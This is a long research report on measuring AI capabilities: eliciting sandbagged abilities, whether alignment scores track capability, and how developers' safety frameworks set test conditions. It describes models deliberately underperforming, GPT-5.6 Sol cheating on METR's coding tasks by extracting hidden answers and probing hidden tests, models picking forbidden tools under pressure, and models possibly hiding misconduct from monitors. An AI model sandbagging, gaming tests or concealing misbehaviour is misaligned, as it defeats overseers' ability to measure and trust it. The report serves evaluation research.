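Le and colleagues challenged the finding that steering fails. They recorded a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found the direction in which the two differed most on average. At five layers, they set the activity in that direction to the value it had when the model answered honestly, rather than adding a fixed amount. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%, and adding random noise to the models recovered almost nothing.

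A direction found with school science questions also restored answers about hazardous biology, so an evaluator might not need dangerous material to look for a dangerous ability. But a direction found in a model told to underperform did not work on a model trained to underperform, even though the questions were the same.

The bigger limitation is that the method needs examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues could produce these because they had the password. When they tried to do without it, recovery fell to about 28%. The 94% to 101% figures therefore show that the ability was easy to restore with the right information, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have at the start.

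The method failed on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, where recovery was −11%, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but only 35% when they required coherent text. A multiple-choice test would have greatly overstated what an attacker could get from this model.

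Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, took a similar approach with attention heads, the components that move information between words. They looked for heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when a model underperformed, then trained small adjustments to those heads alone. They compared this with other methods on four Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

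| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, although it had worked well on such models in earlier studies. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations only from the general knowledge test MMLU, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice questions need many examples. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that the instruct model knew almost nothing, even though it got half the answers right when given five examples in the prompt.

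No method was best on all four models, so an evaluator should try several and use the highest score. Repeating each method also helps. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it five times. Its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77% but varied by about 32 points between runs, so a single unlucky run could have made a capable model look incapable.

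### Artificial and natural sandbagging

Abilities that researchers hide on purpose are probably easier to recover than those a model hid on its own would be. A password lock is a simple rule, which makes it easy to train away. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might also adapt to the evaluator's methods, for instance by doing well on any task that looked like training and continuing to underperform on the rest.

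In other ways, artificial cases may be harder to detect than natural ones. The red team in the auditing game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about when to do it. A model that sandbagged without being deliberately trained to might have to work this out during the test, and today's reasoning models do much of their reasoning in text that an evaluator can read. Redwood Research points out that such a model would also face a dilemma, because its low scores would look out of place if it underperformed on only a few tasks, but underperforming on many would mean working against all the engineers trying to make it better at them. This dilemma is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as deceiving a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

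Two experiments come a little closer to natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch with the password lock in place, instead of adding it later. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce a model that got 85% of questions right normally and 4% when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Their recovery method restored almost all of the difference. But the method failed in three of four usable attempts when they trained models this way to write free text instead of choosing an answer.

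High recovery rates on password-locked models should therefore be treated as a minimum requirement for a method. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers deliberately put there, evaluators shouldn't rely on it to show that a real model lacks one. Even with a method that passes, evaluators still don't know the value of r for a model that hides its abilities in some other way.

### Knowledge that was never in the training data

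All these models had an ability that could be recovered, because their developers had suppressed it without removing it. Developers can also do this by accident. Some use "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous material, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which it only hid the material. Taylor and colleagues list failed unlearning as one way a developer could accidentally create a sandbagging model. Such a model would fail a direct evaluation and might then regain the ability with very little fine-tuning.

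A developer can instead leave the material out of pretraining. The models in the first section that resisted malicious fine-tuning came from a study of this approach, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained several models from scratch, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with existing defences added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

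The contrast with password-locked models, which often needed only one demonstration, is what we would expect if fine-tuning takes much less data to reveal an ability than to teach one. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and models were different. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models that were locked from the start. These models had still seen the correct answers during training, and a moderate amount of data unlocked them, which suggests that the timing of a safeguard matters less than whether the model ever learned the material.

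A failed test therefore means more when the developer can show that the training data lacked the relevant material. The evaluator then has a reason to expect failure that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation or on finding the right prompt. In the formula, filtering the training data lowers p, the probability that the model had the ability to begin with, while better elicitation raises r.

But filtering supports only a limited claim that a model cannot do something. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Greenblatt and colleagues would not count this as having the capability, for the same reason that they exclude the French dictionary, but the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker. If the released model will have web access, the evaluator should test it with web access, and should also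 give it any documents that a determined attacker could plausibly find.

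## Can capability and alignment be scored on separate axes?

If a model fails a test that it could have passed, the failure is evidence about its alignment. But an evaluator must first establish that the model could have passed, so judging alignment this way depends on measuring capability. This dependence is a problem for scoring the two on separate axes.

### Misaligned or incompetent

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on the programming model Codex, defines misalignment in terms of capability. Informally, a model is misaligned if it can do what the user wants but doesn't, and only incompetent if it can't.

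Under the more precise version, a model that gives answer B when the user would prefer answer A is misaligned if it can give A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. It counts as capable of a task if prompting, a small amount of fine-tuning or a direct change to its internals would get it to do the task, or if it can do something else that requires the same ability. For example, a model that can repair a certain kind of bug must be able to recognise it.

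The researchers tested Codex on 158 short Python problems. For 30 of them, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs one time too many. They placed three solved examples before each problem, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

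The results with correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that light fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction to write correct code. They therefore treated both conditions as met and concluded that Codex was misaligned.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also considers the objection that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that they confuse the model, leaving it unable to write good code after them. That would be a lack of capability under those conditions. The paper calls this unlikely because the public code that Codex learned from contains plenty of similar mistakes. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the training distribution.

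Under this definition, evaluators can't judge a model's alignment without first judging its capability. Suppose a model writes 30 faulty programs out of 100, and the best known prompt would reduce that to 10. If the model can tell what the user wants, 20 of the failures count as misalignment and 10 as incompetence. A year later, someone finds that light fine-tuning reduces the number to 2. Now 28 of the original failures count as misalignment, although the model's behaviour towards its users hasn't changed. But the definition excludes techniques that add new abilities, so before reclassifying the failures, the evaluator has to decide whether the fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it.

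The trend with model size is also hard to interpret, because the gap can grow with capability alone. Suppose buggy examples reduce every model's successes by a fifth. A small model that solves 10% of problems drops to 8%, and a large one that solves 50% drops to 40%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, even though both models are equally prone to copying bugs. The larger gap still matters to users, but it doesn't show that the larger model is more prone to copying bugs.

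### Three kinds of independence

People who call capability and alignment independent may mean one of three things. The two are conceptually independent if evaluators can define and score each without first scoring the other. They are statistically independent if, across a group of models, one score doesn't help predict the other. They are causally independent if a developer can change one through training without changing the other.

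Height and weight are independent in some senses but not others. We can measure either without the other, so they are conceptually independent. They are not statistically independent, because taller people tend to be heavier. But an adult can lose weight without getting shorter.

A lack of correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't establish that the two are causally independent. Suppose safety training makes every model slightly less capable, but the developers with the strongest models also do the most safety training. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the scores uncorrelated even though safety training reduced each model's capability.

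Under OpenAI's definition, capability and alignment are not fully independent concepts, because nobody can apply the definition without judging a model's capability. The definition doesn't settle whether the two scores correlate in practice or whether training can change one without changing the other.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely common safety benchmarks track general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the main component of the scores, much as Zhang and colleagues later did in their study of shared fine-tuning. This component explained 70.8% of the variance. They then measured how well a model's score on this component predicted its rank on safety benchmarks.

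Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences closely followed capability. MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions graded by language models, correlated with capability at 0.79. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, correlated with it at 0.62. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams correlate at 0.82. The two alignment benchmarks' correlations with training compute were almost the same as with capability.

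The result makes sense because people usually prefer correct, clear answers, and more capable models write more of them. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better "alignment" score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend reporting how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

This is good evidence against using these two benchmarks to measure alignment separately, but weaker evidence about alignment in other senses. For example, a model that gave clear and accurate help with a crime might please the person who asked. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would be useless even though their correlation would be about zero.

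### Two tools that do the same job

*PropensityBench* tries to remove ability from the test. Each task gives the model two tools that are supposed to achieve the same result, one safe and one forbidden. The model doesn't need to be able to break into a computer or make a pathogen, because calling the forbidden tool simulates doing so. The instructions state what harm the forbidden tool would do.

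The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error isn't its fault. The evaluator then increases the pressure with messages about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of resources. The score is how often the model uses the forbidden tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79% of cases. Models' scores correlated at only about 0.10 with a general ranking of models.

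The design largely removes the need for technical skill, but it can't remove the need for comprehension. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's rate of using them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. The researchers see this as shallow alignment, in which a model reacts to alarming words rather than consequences. But o4-mini may often have failed to connect the warning with the renamed tool. Under OpenAI's 2021 definition, a model that chooses a harmful option is misaligned only if it can recognise that option as harmful, so the evaluator would have to check this ability first.

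### Knowing what the user wants

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied whether a model can work out which task a user has in mind. In one example, a simulated user who wants a toy excavator starts by saying only "I need something to keep him busy". The model can ask questions before it commits to a task. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. The alignment score depends on the rank r of the correct task at the moment the model commits:

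score = 1 − (r − 1) / 14

The score is 1 if the correct task is at the top and 0 if it is at the bottom. The researchers tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks, and compared these scores with how well the models did when the task was fully specified.

In shopping, all 14 models were about equally capable, scoring between 81.1% and 88.4% on specified tasks, but their alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Capability varied more in the other two settings, where it explained 43% of the variance in alignment scores for professional work and 50% for computer tasks. In both, another 39% of the variance was unrelated to capability. The statistical evidence for that 39% is stronger for computer tasks (p = 0.017) than for professional work (p = 0.055).

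The part of the scores unrelated to capability is probably not just noise. After Dai and colleagues removed the effect of capability, models that did well in one setting still tended to do well in the others.

It is less clear that the unrelated part is alignment. "Capability" in this study means skill at carrying out a specified task, but finding out what somebody wants is also a skill. In a small shopping study, people identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model. The models' median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read conversations conducted by people, so their main weakness was asking questions. Identifying the right task is a capability by the criterion of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, because nobody can be too good at it.

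Choosing when to stop asking looks more like a propensity. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average in every setting, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight. So the 39% may combine a second capability with a propensity. That is a good reason to measure it separately, but it is only weak evidence for an alignment axis.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies gave different answers mainly because they measured different things. The table's correlations for Dai and colleagues are the square roots of the shares of variance they reported.

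| Study | What counted as alignment | Measure of capability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, MT-Bench | Answers that graders prefer | Main component of 12 benchmarks | 0.79 |
| Ren and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Answers that people vote for | Main component of 12 benchmarks | 0.62 |
| Dai and colleagues, professional work | Identifying the intended task | Score on the specified task | 0.66 |
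| Dai and colleagues, computer tasks | Identifying the intended task | Score on the specified task | 0.71 |
| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding a forbidden tool | General ranking of models | About 0.10 |

Ren and colleagues disagree with Dai and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. The correlation of 0.79 that Ren and colleagues found accounts for about 62% of the variance. The remaining 38% is almost the same as the 39% that Dai and colleagues treat as a separate axis. The comparison is rough, because Ren and colleagues worked with ranks and some of their 38% must be noise. Even so, researchers could truthfully report from the same data either that alignment mostly follows capability or that a large part of it doesn't.

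*PropensityBench* is the outlier, and its choice of test probably explains most of the difference. MT-Bench rewards better answers, so skill directly raises the score. Skill has much less influence in *PropensityBench*, where the model chooses between two equally easy tools.

The measure of capability matters too. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

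A measure with a reliability of 1 has no random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.7, the measured correlation is 0.56. Capability would then seem to explain 31% of the variance instead of 64%. A measure can also miss relevant abilities. Dai and colleagues took some of their capability scores from a public leaderboard but ran their own test with as little reasoning as each model allowed. If the leaderboard let the models reason for longer, that difference could account for some of the 39%.

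The range of models can have a larger effect. Ren and colleagues included chat models with 0.5 billion parameters and others with 70 billion, while *PropensityBench* tested frontier models, which differ much less in capability. If r is the correlation in a varied group, and u is the spread of capability in a narrower group as a fraction of the original, the standard correction for a restricted range gives:

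correlation in the narrower group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.79 and u = 0.2, the correlation falls to about 0.25. Scores on the same alignment test could therefore track capability closely across all models but seem almost unrelated to it among the leading ones.

Small samples add uncertainty but probably can't explain the whole gap. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. With a dozen models, a correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6. A claim that capability and alignment are "orthogonal" needs many more than a dozen models and a statement of which tests it covers.

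### Changing alignment through training data

Correlations can't show what happens when a developer tries to change one model's alignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

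The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action after pretraining, and their average scores on seven capability benchmarks after the chat training that followed.

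| Material about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. The benefit of the positive documents remained after the models went through identical chat training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

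Alignment scores can change a great deal while the average capability score changes only slightly. Adding the positive documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average capability score by 2 points, compared with 4 points when they were added throughout. Some individual scores fell much further than the average. With the documents added throughout pretraining, scores on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense each fell by 11 points, while the score for following instructions stayed the same.

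Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the pretraining with different random seeds, so they don't know how much of the 2 to 4 points would occur by chance. The original web text had also been heavily tuned for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores. The loss of capability could therefore be smaller than it looks. The experiment also didn't test whether a developer can improve capability without changing alignment.

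Alignment scores, like scores on a mathematics benchmark, may partly reflect preparation for the test. On average, the model read about 2,800 documents related to each article question. The large improvement on textbook questions shows that it didn't merely memorise answers. But those questions tested the same kind of decision in the same format, and practice of that kind also carried over to new questions in the MuSR experiment. Reading thousands of stories about AI systems resisting temptation prepares a model well for multiple-choice questions on the subject, but the model may not behave as well when using real tools on a long task, which these small models couldn't do.

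### Modelling propensity and capability together

If one score reflects both capability and propensity, evaluators can try to estimate the two together. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model succeeds only if it is able to do the task and also inclined to do it, and that these are independent:

P(success) = P(able) × P(inclined)

A score of 40% could mean that the model is able to answer 80% of the questions and inclined to answer them 50% of the time, or the reverse. The evaluator can find out which by adding easy questions that the model is certainly able to answer. If it scores 50% on those, it is inclined to answer 50% of the time, and its ability on the harder questions must be 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 80%. This assumes the model is equally inclined to answer both kinds of question, which would be false if it sandbagged only on the hard ones.

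Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use easy questions in a similar way, but in their formula a model succeeds only if its propensity falls within a band, whose width depends on the question. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money but has a slight preference for red. If the red pot contains 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, this preference is enough to cause the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains 200 dollars, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

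The researchers wrote guidelines for rating the band on a scale from −3 to 3, and a language model applied them to each question. They then estimated a model's propensity by finding the value that best explained which questions it got right. They checked the method by prompting models towards either extreme, such as recklessness or caution. In most cases the estimated propensity closely tracked the prompts. The method failed for some combinations of model and propensity, including one Qwen model's attitude to risk.

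They next tested whether propensities help predict success on questions that also require ability. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. A model that declines every question scores 50%, and so does one that answers every question and gets all the answerable ones right. A good prediction therefore has to account for how likely a model is to answer when the text has no answer.

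For each model, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right. One version used only ratings of what each question demanded on the 18 scales developed by Zhou and colleagues. Another also used ratings of how much the question depended on a willingness to answer without knowing. They scored each version by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the willingness ratings raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

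Adding propensity ratings also improved predictions on six other benchmarks, none of them designed around a propensity, by 0.019 when the program had no training data from the benchmark. Predictions improved for 10 of 12 models, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0068). When the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

These gains are real but small, and the propensity ratings may also reflect some kinds of difficulty that the 18 scales missed. The results support measuring propensity and capability together, but they don't show that evaluators can separate the two cleanly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks in which models act on their own.

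### When cheating decides the capability score

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much propensities can matter in such tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

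Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

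METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its outputs are the same. The choice also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

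Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 10 tasks, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. A model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard, in which case 60% is too high. In METR's test, leaving them out also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

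In the notation of the first section, the scoring rule is part of T, so the three scores METR calculated measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often a user would get an honest solution, while counting it as success measures how often the model can get past the checks, which might matter to someone worried about hacking. Neither measures what Sol could have done honestly if it had tried.

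Knowing that would also help settle what kind of failure the cheating was. Under OpenAI's 2021 definition, Sol was misaligned on a task if it could have solved the task honestly and knew that the user wanted it to. If it couldn't, it still broke the rules, but its failure to produce an honest solution would count as incompetence under that definition. An evaluator therefore has to assess Sol's capability to judge its conduct, but calculating the capability score also requires a judgement about conduct.

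More testing can resolve this circularity. The evaluator could rerun the same tasks after fixing the loopholes, or state more clearly what the model must not do. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Fixing loopholes is the better option because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions, but it only works for loopholes the evaluator has found.

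METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable given the available evidence, but it makes the conclusion less independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

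The amount of cheating that evaluators detect is also hard to interpret, because a low rate can come from better alignment or from better concealment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misalignment. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR believes that an ordinary pre-release test can't determine which explanation is correct, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

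## How do safety frameworks handle the dependence on training, and what should an evaluation report?

A developer that wants to act on a capability score has to decide which version of the model to test and how much help to give it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Developers wrote these frameworks as voluntary commitments, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cites California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The wording of a company's testing rules may therefore matter to regulators as well as to its staff.

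### Conditions written into the thresholds

Developers already write some test conditions into their capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. A model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity with extra tools. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way for models to cross the threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

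In the notation S(M, T, A), these thresholds specify the tasks T and part of the permitted help A, such as the user, the tools or the price. They don't specify how much further training the user may give the model. A novice with a fine-tuned copy might get much more help than a novice with the released product, and the definitions don't specify which of the two should be compared with the threshold.

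One threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) depends on real use instead of a test. A model reaches it when people have used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind explains that outsiders may try much harder than its own evaluators to bring out most kinds of dangerous ability, so evaluations of those abilities have to be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than its own staff do, so their everyday work is a demanding test. The disadvantage is that a company can confirm the acceleration only after it has begun.

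### Which version, and with how much help?

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and asks what the model could do without mitigations, which include safety fine-tuning. Taken literally, this means testing a version without refusal training, although the passage on testing doesn't mention one. Evaluators try to add "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Scaffolding is the software around the model, and inference compute is the computing power it uses to answer. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, but the rule doesn't require it.

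Anthropic's policy used to be more specific about elicitation. The first version, in 2023, called for evaluators to use 1% of compute for it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a requirement to match the effort expected from potential adversaries, because detailed methods quickly go out of date. The current version, from July 2026, has neither rule. Anthropic now promises to publish evaluation results and explain its reasoning about risk. This lets it choose methods that suit the model, but gives outsiders no minimum standard to check its evaluations against.

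OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" during development and before deployment. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes this or to assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true score. The second option depends on the evidence for the limit, because if a model can hide any amount of ability, a score of 30% is compatible with a true score of 100%.

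*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train and test versions specialised in dangerous tasks, such as designing new biological weapons. When it was written, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited public evidence that OpenAI was doing it. OpenAI's adversarial training of gpt-oss is one clear example of such a test.

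A commenter objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people go on building better software around it. A reply agreed but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and don't seem to test even those. A modest first rule would be for companies to test any specialised version they have already made for a relevant field. That would cost far less than training a new version for every danger.

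| | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New frontier models before first external release | Publicly deployed models, and internal ones with significantly greater risks than earlier reports covered | Models within the framework's scope, during development and before deployment |
| Elicitation | Scaffolding, inference compute and other augmentations | No set method | Enough to detect the threshold levels |
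| Fine-tuning on the dangerous task | Possible, but not named | Not required | A commitment, according to the former employee's essay |
| What leads to another assessment | A material gain in capability that could undermine the case for safety | A report every three to six months, or sooner for a significantly more capable model | Each deployment the framework covers |

### Testing again after more training

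From 2024 until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the company's policy tied new assessments to training. Evaluators had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for more efficient training methods, or after six months of improvements made since pretraining. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic has to compare the models' capabilities before it can apply this rule, so a poor comparison could delay the analysis that would correct it.

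After a round of post-training, Google DeepMind compares the new version of a model with the last one it fully assessed. This quicker check covers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may include short versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

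This should work well for broad upgrades, but it could miss narrow ones. A few thousand examples of laboratory troubleshooting might make a model much better at that task without changing its scores on general benchmarks. OLMo 3's general knowledge score barely changed when its mathematics performance collapsed, and a narrow gain could be just as hard to detect. Because the developer knows what it added to the training data, it could run the relevant dangerous-capability test whenever the new material closely resembles a dangerous task, regardless of the general benchmark scores.

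### Two assessments from August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. "With the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

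A success is easier to interpret than a failure, so whether refusal training and safety filters were active during the tests matters less to this verdict. If OpenAI had concluded that Astra fell below the threshold, readers would have needed to know whether the filters were off, and how many attempts and which tools the evaluators allowed.

Because OpenAI's Critical rules apply during development, the finding also affected training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting the framework. The disclosure also followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by another OpenAI model, so the Astra finding was not the only reason for tighter safeguards. Still, OpenAI acted while the result was uncertain, as several developers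 had done after inconclusive biological tests in 2025.

Anthropic's most recent assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on a claim of inability. The first claim in its argument about misaligned models is that they "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The rest of the argument concerns how likely severe misalignment is and whether safeguards such as monitoring would limit the harm. Anthropic lists as limitations the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. Both concern r, the probability that elicitation reveals an ability that is present.

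Claims that a model cannot do something become harder to defend as models improve. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company wanted. Anthropic therefore also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. This is reasonable, but judging whether a model would sabotage its developer's work is almost as subjective as judging what it can do.

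### The assumptions behind a low score

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. The three main assumptions they list for an existing model are that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that a model that fails the test would also fail the dangerous task, and that the elicitation was adequate.

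What counts as adequate depends on who might cause the harm. For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify the assumption by giving evaluators more than attackers will have. For example, evaluators could fine-tune a model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. But if the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently show that they had done so.

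Many safety plans also rely on tests of today's models to predict whether the next ones will be dangerous. Developers look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training compute doubles. If the precursor appears after a 30% increase in compute and the dangerous ability after an 80% increase, both will appear before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap between the two, or even be sure that the precursor will come first. They add that evaluators need to track data quality, model design and training methods as well as compute.

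Fine-tuning a model before testing it might reveal precursors to dangerous capabilities well before a direct evaluation would. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used fine-tuning to detect improvement on MMLU at about 23 times less compute. The benefit could be much smaller for dangerous tasks, though, since much of the delay on MMLU came from its answer format.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Since they believe several can't currently be justified, this requirement would probably stop much of today's frontier development. People who find it too strict can still support the disclosure rule, which would show how much of a safety claim depends on assumptions.

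### One model, four kinds of access

The verdict of a safety evaluation can depend on how the developer releases the model. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has set a threshold of 50% on a test of 200 dangerous laboratory tasks. With its refusal training and filters active, the model scores 12% as released and 31% with better prompting and tools. After fine-tuning on 500 worked examples, which also removes the refusals, it scores 58% without filters.

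| Access | Score that matters most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service without fine-tuning | 31% | Below the threshold |
| Service that lets customers fine-tune | 58%, unless the developer blocks harmful training data | Above the threshold |
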